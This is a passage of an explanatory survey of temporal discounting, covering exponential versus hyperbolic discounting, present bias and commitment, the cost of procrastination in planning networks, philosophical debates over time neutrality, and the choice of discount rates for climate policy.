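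Koopmans reached exponential discounting without considering changes of plan. His agent ranks whole streams of consumption at one date. He assumed some technical conditions, the independence between periods that Frederick and colleagues question in Samuelson's sum, and a *stationary* ranking. Stationarity means that if the agent prefers one plan to another, it must also prefer the first when both are pushed back a year and given the same first year. The weight of each year relative to the year before must then be the same however far off the years are, so the weights are exponential.

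### Is an inconsistent agent irrational?

Many economists took Strotz's theorem to show that exponential discounting is the only rational kind. The usual argument is that others can exploit an inconsistent agent through a repeatable series of trades called a *money pump*. In Loewe's version, Alex would rather have €11 in 24 hours than €10 in 22 hours, but would rather have €10 at once than €11 in two hours. A trader, Helene, promises him €11 in 24 hours if he pays her €10 in 22. When the time comes to pay, Alex would prefer to keep his €10, and Helene lets him keep it in return for €11.01 two hours later. Then she owes him €11 and he owes her €11.01, so she gains a cent and can repeat the trades for as long as he agrees.

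A trader could take far more than a cent. Suppose someone applies the weight 1/(1 + 0.1t) to money t days away. On day 0 they would give up $100 on day 30 for anything over $105 on day 32. On day 30 they would promise almost $120 on day 32 to get the $100 back. The trader can keep nearly $15 from each such pair of trades. The trader can't profit this way from an exponential discounter, because the sum on day 32 that they consider equal to $100 on day 30 is the same on day 0 as on day 30.

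Loewe doubts that this argument shows much about rationality. The pump works only on someone who does not see the next trade coming. People could refuse to deal with anyone they caught operating one, and behave inconsistently everywhere else without harm. The scheme would also have to earn the trader enough to be worth the trouble. And Loewe notes, crediting the economists Albrecht and Weber, that many decisions are binding. Someone who signs a contract that cannot be reopened can discount hyperbolically without ever getting the chance to reverse the choice.

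*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a recent philosophy paper, adds the case of a person who discounts at 5% in every period except one, when the rate is 4.99%. She could in principle be exploited, but only by someone ready to take advantage of a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point. If she has good reason to think that nobody is, it is hard to see what is irrational about her discounting. The risk of exploitation is therefore a practical reason to be consistent, and its strength depends on whom the agent deals with.

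A consistent agent can still be imprudent. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.5 per day will plan to spend nearly everything this week and then do so. Strotz relays a remark that an inconsistent spendthrift may be more careful with money than a consistent planner who discounts more steeply.

Another objection is that if Alex wanted one thing on Friday and wants another on Saturday, it isn't clear why Friday's preference should win. Loewe sees no reason to give a past self more moral authority than a present one. Strotz thought the question had no answer, since a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared such a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income of an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. In practice, Strotz would trust people to choose between dates that are all at least a couple of years away, but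 would worry about choices that bring pleasure now and drawbacks later. Philosophers including Arif Ahmed, Richard Pettigrew and Craig Callender have also challenged the claim that rational agents must discount exponentially.

#### A new argument for exponential discounting

Koopmans's stationarity concerns choices made at a single date, so an agent can violate it without ever changing its mind. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* uses the economist Yoram Halevy's distinction between three conditions. Each requires an agent to answer two questions the same way.

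| Condition | Questions that must get the same answer |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | On day 0: 100 now or 115 in two days? Also on day 0: 100 on day 30 or 115 on day 32? |
| Consistency | On day 0: 100 on day 30 or 115 on day 32? On day 30: the same question |
| Invariance | On day 0: 100 now or 115 in two days? On day 30: 100 now or 115 in two days? |

Any two of these conditions imply the third. The hyperbolic agent violates stationarity, but this leads to a reversal only because the agent satisfies invariance: it treats a two-day wait the same way on day 30 as it would have on day 0. Someone else might give the same answers on day 0 and then, on day 30, wait for the 115 as planned. She would violate invariance, and Helene could make no money from her.

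This weakens the evidence from experiments such as Thaler's. Experimenters usually ask all their questions in one sitting, which tests stationarity but doesn't show whether people would change their minds later. The few experimenters who asked the same people again later found that many violated invariance, and that many of those who changed their minds had given stationary answers at first.

The new argument starts from two claims about rational agents. The first is that a rational agent should not care whether an event is past, present or future. An agent who accepts this will not change its ranking of options merely because "now" has moved, so it satisfies consistency. The second is that a rational agent should not care about an event's calendar date in itself, which gives invariance. Consistency and invariance together imply stationarity, and stationarity, with the standard conditions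 for a well-behaved utility function, gives exponential discounting.

The paper calls both claims forms of temporal neutrality, but they are weaker than time neutrality, the view that equal utility counts equally whenever it occurs. An agent that halves the weight of utility with every day of delay can accept both, because they determine the shape of the discount function but not its rate.

The paper itself raises objections to both claims. People change in ways that seem rational. Someone whose favorite ice cream changes from chocolate to coffee has no reason to keep ordering chocolate. Calendar dates also matter, since people have birthdays and expect to be dead by some date. Strotz has the best reply to the point about dates, which is to include them in the utility of the outcome, so that champagne on a birthday is a different good from champagne the day after. Changes in the person are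 harder to handle, and the paper allows that the case for exponential discounting may hold only while someone's preferences are stable. The argument shows what a defender of exponential discounting has to believe, but someone who sides with Saturday's Alex against Friday's will reject the premise that yields consistency.

### Acting naively, with foresight or under a commitment

Economists often study inconsistency with a simpler discount function than the hyperbolic one. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where β is an extra factor below 1 on everything that is not immediate. This extra discounting is called *present bias*. From the next period onwards, the weights fall by the same factor δ each period, so all the inconsistency comes from applying β to later periods but not to the present.

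O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that in February almost anyone would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would put the work off. Present bias explains both choices. In February β applies to both dates and cancels out, but on 1 April it applies only to the eight hours, so if δ is 1, anyone with a β below 0.875 will wait.

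Such a person's choice depends on whether they foresee their own later choices. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the enjoyment lost rises from 3 on the first Saturday to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose. With δ at 1 and no present bias, the person writes it on the first Saturday, losing 3. The table shows what happens when β is 1/2.

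| Saturday | Cost that day | Naive person | Person with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Expects to pay 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and waits | Knows they will pay 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and waits |
| 2 | 5 | Expects to pay 8 next week, which counts as 4, and waits | Knows that waiting means paying 13, which counts as 6.5, and writes the report |
| 3 | 8 | Expects to pay 13 next week, which counts as 6.5, and waits | Would wait, for the same reason |
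| 4 | 13 | Has to write the report | Has already finished |

The naive person's only mistake is about what they will do next week. Each Saturday they intend to write the report on the following one, and they end up losing 13. The person with foresight works backwards, as in Bellman's method, but treats each later self as a separate person with different preferences. They see that on the third Saturday they would put the report off again, so they write it on the second.

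Foresight can also make things worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin keep the same films and numbers, but the person has a coupon for one film and no report to write. Someone without present bias waits for the best film, worth 13. The naive person intends to do the same but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 now beats half of 13. The person with foresight knows they would give in then, so on the second Saturday they would compare 5 now with half of 8 and go. On the first Saturday they therefore compare 3 now with half of 5, and see the worst film. Since they expect to give in later, they have little reason to wait.

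Foresight can make someone act earlier than a person with no present bias would. Suppose a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, missing televised sport worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. A student with no present bias would write it on Saturday, for the highest net gain of 10. A student with foresight and a β of 1/2 realises that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday for a net gain of 9.

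Lattimore and Hutter treat an artificial agent's successive selves in the same way, as players in a game who each choose one action. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is always a policy from which no single self would want to depart. The agent that waited forever does much better with this kind of foresight. It knows that if it passes up the 2/3 at the second step, its next self will hold out for a reward too far away for its current self to care about, so it takes the 2/3. But more than one policy may meet this condition. Another has the agent take the 1/2 at the first step, and the theory does not determine which one the selves should adopt. Lattimore and Hutter count this as a further reason to build agents with time-consistent discounting.

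#### Binding oneself

The agent can also remove the option of abandoning its plan, or attach a penalty to it. This is *commitment*, which Strotz calls precommitment. He opens his article with Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the Sirens' song. His everyday examples include insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs that people join despite poor returns. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

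The commitment an agent would choose depends on when it can make one. On the first Saturday, the person with the report would commit to writing it on the second, which is when a person with foresight writes it anyway. A week earlier, with β applying to all four dates, they would have committed to the first. A commitment is worth more with the film coupon. On the first Saturday, the person with foresight would gladly commit to seeing the best film, since half of 13 is more than 3. A naive person gains nothing from being offered a commitment because they see no need for one.

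O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people have some foresight, since people pay for savings clubs and alcohol clinics, but underestimate how often they will give in. Smokers, for example, keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit tomorrow. Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because their tastes and opportunities may change in ways they cannot foresee, so they also pay to keep their options open. Commitment can even favour the present over the future, as when someone borrows to pay for a holiday and binds their later self to repay the loan.

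### How large the losses can become

The naive person writes the report at a cost of 13 when it could have been 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that such losses can be severe even when β is very close to 1. If costs are limited, a small bias never leads to a very bad choice on any one occasion, but a naive person can make the same slightly bad choice many times. Someone with foresight and a small bias loses little when the costs are immediate. When the rewards are immediate, as with the film coupon, it is the person with foresight who can lose a great deal from a small bias.

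The economist George Akerlof once put off posting a package for months. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) uses his story to study how bad such delays can get. Suppose that posting the package is a burden of 50, each day without it adds 5, and β is 0.8. If he waits, he bears 5 today and 50 tomorrow. He counts tomorrow's 50 as 40, so waiting seems to total 45, which is less than the 50 he would bear by posting it today. The same is true every day, and after thirty days the delay alone has added 150.

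Delay does much more harm if the job gets harder over time. A naive agent with a β of 0.9 will keep putting off a job that grows by 10% a day, because doing it tomorrow always seems to take only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the effort of doing it now. After 50 days the job takes 117 times as much effort as at the start. In general, the agent will keep delaying if the effort grows at each step by any factor below 1/β. With a β of 1/2, the effort can nearly double each time, and ten delays can multiply it almost a thousandfold.

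Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a network of stages, where each move from one stage to another takes some effort. At every stage, a naive agent chooses the path to the goal that seems to take the least effort, counting the next move in full and multiplying later ones by β. In one network with a β of 1/2, the agent rejects a route that takes 20 units of effort for one that seems easier, changes its mind halfway along, and ends up spending 26. Kleinberg and Oren prove that losses can grow exponentially with the size of the network only if it contains a large copy of Akerlof's problem, a long chain of stages with a way to the goal from each. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirms their conjecture that this structure is the worst case. A naive agent therefore risks much smaller losses on a task with few opportunities to postpone the end than on one with many.

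An agent that is free to quit can also waste effort on work it never completes. Suppose the first stage of a project takes 1 unit of effort, the second takes 4, and the reward at the end is worth 7. With a β of 1/2, the agent at first counts the total effort as 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward as 3.5, so it starts. At the second stage, the effort is immediate and counts as the full 4, while the reward still counts as 3.5, so the agent gives up.

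Taking away an option can keep a present-biased agent from abandoning its plan, though it could never help a time-consistent one. Kleinberg and Oren describe a three-week course with two projects and a reward of 16 for completing both. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4, and a week with two takes 9. A student with a β of 1/2 does nothing in the first week, intending to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week she decides to leave both for the third. Doing both then takes 9 units of effort immediately, while the reward counts as only 8, so she drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she completes the course with a total effort of 9.

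Deadlines are harder to design for more complicated tasks. Kleinberg and Oren find that a designer must sometimes leave in options the agent will never use, because a naive agent may keep going only while it believes it will take an easier route later. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* proves that finding a set of options that will get the agent to its goal is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every large task.

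## Is it rational to care less about something only because it comes later?

A consistent agent can still discount very steeply. If it halves the weight of utility with every day of delay, one unit today counts as much as one unit on every later day combined. Whether anything is wrong with this depends on whether delay is itself a reason to care less.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, supposes that someone can have one good thing now or another later. She is certain that she will be alive for the later one and that it will be worth as much to her then as the earlier one is now. Interest, growing wealth and risk therefore give her no reason to prefer the earlier one. If she still prefers it, she does so only because it comes sooner.

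In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene imagines a researcher offering a volunteer one cookie now or two tomorrow. She prefers the one now for several reasons, such as that tomorrow's might be stale, but mainly because she would get to eat it sooner. Offered one cookie in seven days or two in eight, she would wait for the two. A believer in time neutrality objects to her first answer. Most economists object only to the combination of answers, because it suggests a preference reversal. A *permissivist* doesn't object to either the first answer or the combination.

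### The argument from arbitrariness

Time neutrality has long had supporters. Plato's Socrates compared choosing between pleasures to weighing the near and the remote together on a balance to see which side is heavier. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that coming earlier or later is "not a reasonable ground" for caring more about one moment's experience than another's. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. John Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, agreed with Sidgwick about neutrality, although Nordhaus has described it as a product of the British utilitarian tradition.

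Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of the debate published in 2024, sets out their argument in steps:

1. A rational agent's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience comes sooner or later is an arbitrary difference.
3. The preferences of an agent with pure time preference depend on that difference.
4. So pure time preference is irrational.

A difference is arbitrary, in this sense, if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. People who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla do not violate the first premise, because they enjoy chocolate more, and enjoyment is a reason to prefer it.

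Stranger cases support the second premise. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. In Podgorski's variant, Garfield so hates the idea of pain on a Monday that he would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday. Pain feels the same to him on both days. His preference never reverses, because he attaches it to calendar dates, so his mistake cannot be inconsistency. The obvious explanation is that the day of the week is no reason to care more or less about pain. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why pain coming sooner is a better reason to care more about it than pain falling on a Monday.

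Some neutralists also argue from prudence. They say that rational people prefer what is better for them overall, and the volunteer who takes one cookie ends up with less than she could have had. Podgorski thinks this argument adds little. A painter who gives up comfort for her art is not irrational, so people may have aims besides their own well-being. To show that getting pleasure early cannot be one of these aims, the neutralist still has to argue that preferring earlier pleasure is arbitrary.

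### Hume's reply

David Hume denied the first premise. He thought reason can correct someone's beliefs, or show that they have chosen a poor means to their end, but does not dictate their basic preferences. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". If he is right, someone with a ρ of 5% a year does not need to justify it.

Hume's followers can still criticise much apparent impatience. If the volunteer takes one cookie now because the delay makes her underestimate how much she will enjoy two tomorrow, she has made a mistake. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed impatience on this kind of error, and Ahmed notes that Hume traced time preference to a similar defect. But if she knows exactly how good the two cookies will be and still prefers the one, a Humean has no grounds to criticise her.

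Less radical views also permit her choice. The philosophers Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson hold that some grounds for a preference are neutral, meaning that they give no reason for or against it. In their view, people may act on such grounds, just as an act is morally permissible if nothing counts against it. Others hold that it is good for people to get what they want. On the simplest version of that view, the volunteer's wish to eat soon gives her a reason to do so.

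Each of these defences also implies that Garfield's preference about Mondays isn't irrational. Parfit thought preferences like Garfield's were so plainly irrational that any theory permitting them must be false. A Humean will accept them, as Hume accepted that it isn't irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. Podgorski leaves this choice to the reader, but finds that attempts to show that nearness in time is less arbitrary than Mondays mostly fail. So probably either both preferences are irrational or neither is.

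This dispute does not depend on human psychology, since it arises for any agent that has preferences. Neither side gives such an agent a reason to be impatient. Hume's view permits a positive ρ, but it equally permits a ρ of zero or a negative one.

### Is anyone impatient purely about time?

The philosopher Craig Callender doubts that the arbitrariness argument applies to any preference people actually have. As Greene reports his view, nobody has a preference about time alone, because the passage of time always brings other changes. People age, their tastes and capacities change, and death comes closer. Callender thinks that a world in which an agent faced none of these changes would be too different from ours to show anyone how to discount in ours.

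Greene replies that the argument applies to any preference based even partly on nearness. Suppose a man picks a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is likely to give him food poisoning. The low price is a good reason, but it does not make the food poisoning a good reason too, even if nobody has ever picked a shop for the food poisoning alone. Similarly, the volunteer may prefer the one cookie partly because the two are less certain. Her doubt is legitimate, but one can still ask whether she should also count nearness.

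Greene seems right about this. A person's discount rate can have several parts, and one can object to ρ even if nobody's rate consists of ρ alone. Callender's doubt still raises a question of fact. Greene concedes that experiments have not proved that nearness itself influences people, but he thinks it plausible because sensitivity to nearness may have evolved as a rough guide to probability. If people turned out to respond only to risk and ageing, neutralists would not object to how anyone behaves.

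The two also disagree about exponential discounting. Invariance is the condition that an agent treats a two-day wait the same way whatever the date. An economist might defend it by citing Sidgwick and Rawls, who hold that a difference in date is no reason to care more or less. Callender considers this defence and rejects it for his own reasons. Greene compares it to quoting an anarchist, who thinks all taxation is theft, in support of a flat tax. Rawls's view implies a discount rate of zero, which conflicts with every other constant rate.

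Greene concludes that exponential discounting at a positive rate is an unstable compromise. He argues that if we may criticise people's basic preferences, we should demand a ρ of zero. If we may not, we should also allow hyperbolic discounting, because it is hard to see why one person must keep to the same rate when two people may have different ones. On his account, economists disliked impatience, then adopted a rule against judging preferences by their content, and so could object only to inconsistency. His case for demanding a ρ of zero is less secure than his case for allowing hyperbolic discounting, because someone could think Garfield irrational and mild impatience harmless, though they would need to explain the difference.

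### Past pains and predictable regret

Neutrality also implies something many people find hard to accept. In a case Podgorski adapts from Parfit, a patient, Dolores, wakes in hospital on a Tuesday with no memory of the day before. Either she had a two-hour operation without anaesthetic on Monday, or she will have a one-hour operation without anaesthetic on Wednesday. Most people in her place would hope they had already had the longer operation. But if the date of a pain is arbitrary, she should hope for the shorter one, even though it is still to come.

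Neutralists who find this absurd need a relevant difference between past and future, and impatient people might hope for a similar difference between the near and distant future. Podgorski looks for one in theories of time and finds little. The "growing block" theory holds that the past is real and the future is not, which if anything is a reason to care more about past pains. Several theories give the present a special status, as the only time at which anyone feels anything. Podgorski therefore thinks philosophers should take present bias, a preference for pleasures happening right now, more seriously than they have. This would be awkward for economists, because extra weight on the present is what makes an agent abandon its plans. A simple objection is that tomorrow's pain will be just as present when it comes.

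Regret seems to offer the neutralist another argument. Applied to the volunteer, it runs as follows:

1. If she takes one cookie today, she will wish tomorrow that she had waited for two.
2. She can foresee this regret, and would not regret waiting.
3. It is irrational to choose an option one will regret over one that one will not.
4. So it is irrational for her to take the one cookie.

In the published version, Greene and the philosopher Meghan Sullivan instead argue against people who, like Dolores, care about future experiences and not past ones. Their example is Jack, who has won a dinner at a French restaurant and may choose any night in the coming week. If he goes on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish the dinner were still ahead of him. He will feel this after any night except the last. To avoid regret he would have to wait until the last night, and Greene and Sullivan think this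 is true even if the food would be worse then.

Jack's case shows why the first premise proves little about the volunteer. Once she has eaten her cookie, she may wish she had waited only because it is gone. If so, she would feel the same even if waiting would have earned her just half a cookie. The second premise is doubtful too. Podgorski points out that Jack would regret choosing a worse dinner as soon as he had booked it, since both dinners would still be in the future. Likewise, an impatient volunteer who chooses to wait will regret that choice today.

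The third premise fails in a case that Podgorski takes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. A diner chooses between two desserts, each of which comes with a pill that changes his tastes. The pill that comes with lemon sorbet makes him love the sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The pill that comes with the ice cream makes him hate both desserts, the ice cream slightly less. Only the ice cream leaves him without regrets, because it is the dessert he will then prefer, but he would still be foolish to choose a dessert he will hate. Predictable regret is a reason to change course only if the later point of view deserves more trust than the present one, which is what the neutralist set out to show.

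### Weaker ties to a later self

Parfit thought that weaker psychological connectedness to the further future, rather than its lateness, might be a reason to care less about it. *Connectedness* is the number of direct psychological links between a person at one time and the same person at another, such as a memory of an earlier experience or a lasting belief or character trait. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so a woman of eighty can be continuous with the girl she was at ten while having few direct links to her. Parfit held that both give people reason for special concern about their own futures. Connectedness fades even though continuity lasts as long as the person does, so he concluded that "I can rationally care less about my further future". Frederick and colleagues called this the most compelling argument for the logic of time preference.

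The philosopher Jeff McMahan supports this view with a thought experiment. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her painlessly within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more happy years, but it would erase her memories and transform her character and values. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking the treatment would be rational, and he attributes this doubt to the weak connection between the patient and the person she would become.

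If Parfit is right, how much someone should discount a future date depends on how closely he is connected to himself at that date, not on how far away it is. Podgorski imagines someone about to undergo a hormonal upheaval that will change his personality for a week and then wear off. He is more closely connected to himself next month than to himself in three days, so he should care *less* about the nearer date. Similarly, someone with Alzheimer's disease should discount more steeply than someone without it. Parfit accepted this, and described his proposal as a new kind of discount rate, applied to the weakening of connections.

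It is also unclear why a weak connection to a future self should make that self's pleasure or pain matter less. Podgorski would take McMahan's treatment, and suggests that people reluctant to take it may be protecting the projects and people they love now rather than discounting their later happiness. His test case is Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and a pill that, for a day, will change his personality and remove all memory of his past life. The operation takes one hour before the pill or two hours while the pill is working. Jekyll should surely choose the single hour. But if weak connection justified giving up decades of happiness, it should also justify leaving two hours of agony to a self he is barely connected to. The wish to avoid pain hardly changes even as people's projects and values do, so a theory based on fading psychological ties does little to justify discounting pain.

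#### Ahmed's objection

Ahmed argues that even if connectedness did justify discounting, it would justify the wrong kind. In Ahmed's example, memories and character traits each carry half the weight of Alice's links to her present self. Each day she loses 50% of her remaining memories and 20% of her remaining traits, rates chosen for simplicity rather than realism. The surviving share is 65% after one day, 44.5% after two and just under 32% after three. If she weights future well-being by this share, the first day of delay multiplies the weight by 0.65, the second by 0.68 and the third by 0.72. The decline slows because memories fade faster than traits, so traits make up a growing part of what remains.

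Alice's discount rate therefore falls with delay, as a hyperbolic discounter's does. On Monday she will give up 10 units of well-being on Wednesday for 14 on Thursday. On Tuesday she will give up those 14 for 9.6 on Wednesday. She ends up 0.4 units worse off on Wednesday and no better off on any other day. Treating continuity as an extra reason for concern does not help, because it acts like a link that never fades and so makes her concern decline even more slowly. She could instead weight each date by the chance that she will still be continuous with herself then. This can give a constant rate, but it amounts to discounting for the risk that she will not survive.

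The argument assumes that Alice discounts in the same way on Tuesday as on Monday, which is the invariance condition (Ahmed calls it "stationarity"). This assumption is natural if she keeps forming new memories to replace the ones she loses. If she formed none, memories would make up a smaller share of her links on Tuesday, and by the same arithmetic she would refuse the second trade. Ahmed admits that an agent who grows more patient at the right pace cannot be exploited, but asks why the length of her past should affect how much she cares about her future. Podgorski answers that the length of her past need not be a reason for anything, since her patience may simply change, and that someone guided by connectedness will discount differently whenever her connections fade at a different speed.

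Podgorski also questions whether being open to exploitation is irrational, since anyone whose tastes change is open to it too. He suggests that impatience may differ from a change of taste, because Alice's discounting on Monday may commit her to approving of the same attitude on Tuesday, and so of a combination that leaves her worse off. He has not found a definition of "approving" that makes this argument work.

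Ahmed's objection applies to any agent that discounts by a sum of links fading at different speeds, whatever the links are. Parfit's argument, however, depends on the agent's psychology, so it gives no reason to discount if the agent keeps all its memories and never changes its aims.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey offers a related defence, comparing our nearer future selves to the friends and relatives whose interests we may put first. Podgorski doubts the comparison. People owe their parents for raising them and have shared years of experience with their friends, but next week's self has done nothing for anyone yet and has shared no more with the present self than next decade's self has.

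### Other people's utility

Family ties are more naturally relevant to decisions that affect later generations. Those decisions need separate treatment because the arguments so far concern an agent's own pleasures and pains. The volunteer who takes one cookie loses out through her own impatience, but when a government discounts utility, one group of people benefits and another loses.

Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes how a positive ρ affects the formulas economists use to rank policies. A policy that takes a unit of well-being from one living person and gives it to another ranks level with doing nothing. If the recipient lives later, the policy ranks as worse than doing nothing unless the benefit exceeds the cost by at least ρ for each year between them. At the 1.5% a year that Nordhaus used in 2007 and 2008, a unit of well-being for someone living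 a century from now counts for less than a quarter of a unit for someone alive today. Stern chose his 0.1% to represent the yearly risk that humanity dies out, not a pure time preference.

The defences of personal impatience do not carry over to choices that affect other people. Even if Hume is right that no basic preference is contrary to reason, people who act on such a preference at others' expense still have to answer a moral complaint. Connectedness does not justify discounting here either, because a taxpayer shares no memories with a stranger alive today or with one born in 2150, so memory gives no reason to rank one above the other. Some economists base their discount rates on how governments have invested. Kelleher replies that this can at best show what nations value, and that it still makes sense to ask what they ought to value.

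The philosopher Simon Caney's basic moral argument for neutrality between generations is that when people live has no bearing on what they deserve or how pressing their needs are, so it should not affect their moral status. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, where δ is the rate of pure time preference, replies that we can care more about some people than others without ranking anyone's status. He cares more about his wife than about anybody else, but does not think everyone is required to care most about her. His reason is *agent-relative*, meaning it comes from his relationship to her. An *agent-neutral* reason, such as her being in greater need, would apply to anyone.

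According to Mogensen, Kelleher made a similar criticism in 2017 of how philosophers usually discuss pure time preference. They assume that an economist's formula is meant to measure how good an outcome is from an impartial point of view, look for an agent-neutral reason to count later people less, and condemn the practice when they find none. But economists can keep the mathematics of Ramsey's theory without his utilitarianism, and use the same formula to describe what a particular generation ought to do, given its own ties and responsibilities. If so, the philosophers have shown that the agent-neutral justification fails but have hardly examined one based on those ties and responsibilities.

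#### Special ties to nearer generations

Mogensen develops a neglected justification for pure time preference, which he calls *discounting for kinship*. The next generation includes our children, nephews and nieces, and most people think we may put them ahead of strangers. We may also favour our grandchildren, though less strongly, and later descendants less strongly still. So each generation may give less weight to its grandchildren's generation than to its children's. Stern, who rejects pure time preference, called this the only ethical argument for it with "some traction".

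Parfit's first objection to using kinship to defend a standard discount rate is that special ties make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm, so they cannot justify discounting it. Mogensen replies that although many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is your own child. He adds that a large decision about climate or resources affects who will be born. After a few centuries, everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed under the other policy, and on some accounts of harm, the choice cannot harm such people. He concludes that it is difficult to rest Parfit's objection on a rule against harming them, but not that their suffering is unimportant.

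Parfit's second objection is that the discount rate would have to decline with time. The step from child to grandchild is large, while the step from the tenth generation to the eleventh hardly matters. At worst a remote descendant is a stranger, and we owe strangers something, so the weights should level off above zero rather than shrink towards it as they do under exponential discounting. Mogensen rightly does not regard this as an argument against discounting for kinship. But a falling rate can lead to the reversals that Strotz described, because each new generation would put its own children first, whatever its grandparents had planned.

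Another limit is that any one person is related to few of the people a policy affects. A Norwegian taxpayer has no special tie to people in Bangladesh today, and so no reason of kinship to put them ahead of people in Bangladesh in 2150. Mogensen thinks this limit largely disappears when humanity decides as a whole, for example on how far to restrain climate change. All the children of the next generation are then "ours", and later generations are more distant relations of the group. This argument requires humanity to have reasons of partiality as a group, beyond those of its members, which an opponent could well deny.

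Even granting that, kinship does not weaken at a steady yearly rate. A man who has one child at twenty and another at forty-five is equally closely related to both, yet a discount rate of 1.5% a year would give the younger child's tenth birthday only about 0.69 times the weight of the elder's. Mogensen accepts that family distance is what matters and that a yearly rate is only a convenient proxy for it. An agent without family or similar ties could not use the argument to justify its own discounting.

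## What other reasons are there to give the future less weight?

A government that sets ρ at zero can still give a dollar's worth of consumption in 2150 less weight than a dollar's worth today. People may be much richer by then, so an extra dollar would do them less good. Humanity may have died out, or a flood may have destroyed whatever the dollar bought. The government may also be unsure which discount rate is right, and that uncertainty changes the rate it should use. Someone who believes in time neutrality can accept all of these reasons, because none of them gives a benefit less weight merely for coming later.

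### A richer future

The Keynes–Ramsey rule gives the growth rate of consumption that suits a given return. Turned round, it gives the return that suits a given growth rate:

r = ρ + ηg

The right-hand side is the *consumption discount rate*, the rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses value per year of delay. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1.5, marginal utility falls by 3% a year, so the discount rate is 3% even when ρ is zero. Greaves (2017) explains in *Discounting for Public Policy* that a small project increases total discounted utility only if it returns more than ρ + ηg.

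Stern and Nordhaus put different numbers into this formula. The table shows what each set implies for $1 trillion of climate damage a century from now. The last two rows combine some of Stern's numbers with some of Nordhaus's.

| | ρ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $5 billion |
| Nordhaus's ρ, Stern's η and g | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
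| Stern's ρ, Nordhaus's η and g | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18 billion |

Greaves gives Nordhaus's rate as 5%, while *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 4.5% for the long term. At those rates the damage is worth about $8 billion and $12 billion today, respectively, still far below Stern's figure.

Philosophers have argued mostly about ρ, but η and g account for more of this gap. Changing only ρ lowers Stern's $249 billion to $63 billion, while changing only η and g lowers it to $18 billion. In *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, Mintz-Woo (2021) thinks η deserves more attention from philosophers.

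One way to choose η is to use the economist Arthur Okun's "leaky bucket" thought experiment. Suppose one person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. A government takes £40,000 from the first, loses three quarters of it on the way, and gives the remaining £10,000 to the second. On the utilitarian model, anyone who thinks this leaves things neither better nor worse must accept an η of about 1.2. Greaves also reports estimates based on behaviour, which range from 2 to 4 for the insurance people buy and are about 2 for British taxes in 1973–4 and 1.3 to 1.4 for British taxes in the late 1990s. With growth at 2% a year, an η of 1.2 adds 2.4 percentage points to the discount rate and an η of 4 adds 8. The insurance estimates are weak evidence here because they reflect how people feel about risks to themselves, which need not match how much a richer generation's gains should count against a poorer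 one's losses.

The formula also uses average consumption, so it doesn't account for who gains. Many of the people whom climate change will harm may be poorer than those who would pay to prevent it, even if the average person is richer by then. With η at 2, an extra unit does four times as much good for someone who consumes half as much as the payer. A high η then strengthens the case for acting. And if the future is poorer overall, that is a reason to give it *more* weight. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, with ρ at 0.1% and η at 2, the discount rate is −1.9%, and a unit of consumption in a century counts as much as nearly seven units today.

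#### Should the rate come from the market?

Nordhaus objects that we don't need to derive the discount rate from ethical judgements, because we can observe the return on investments. He cites figures of around 6%. Even if the return were only 4%, he points out, matching it would require a ρ of 2.7% with Stern's η and g, or an η of 3 with Stern's ρ and g.

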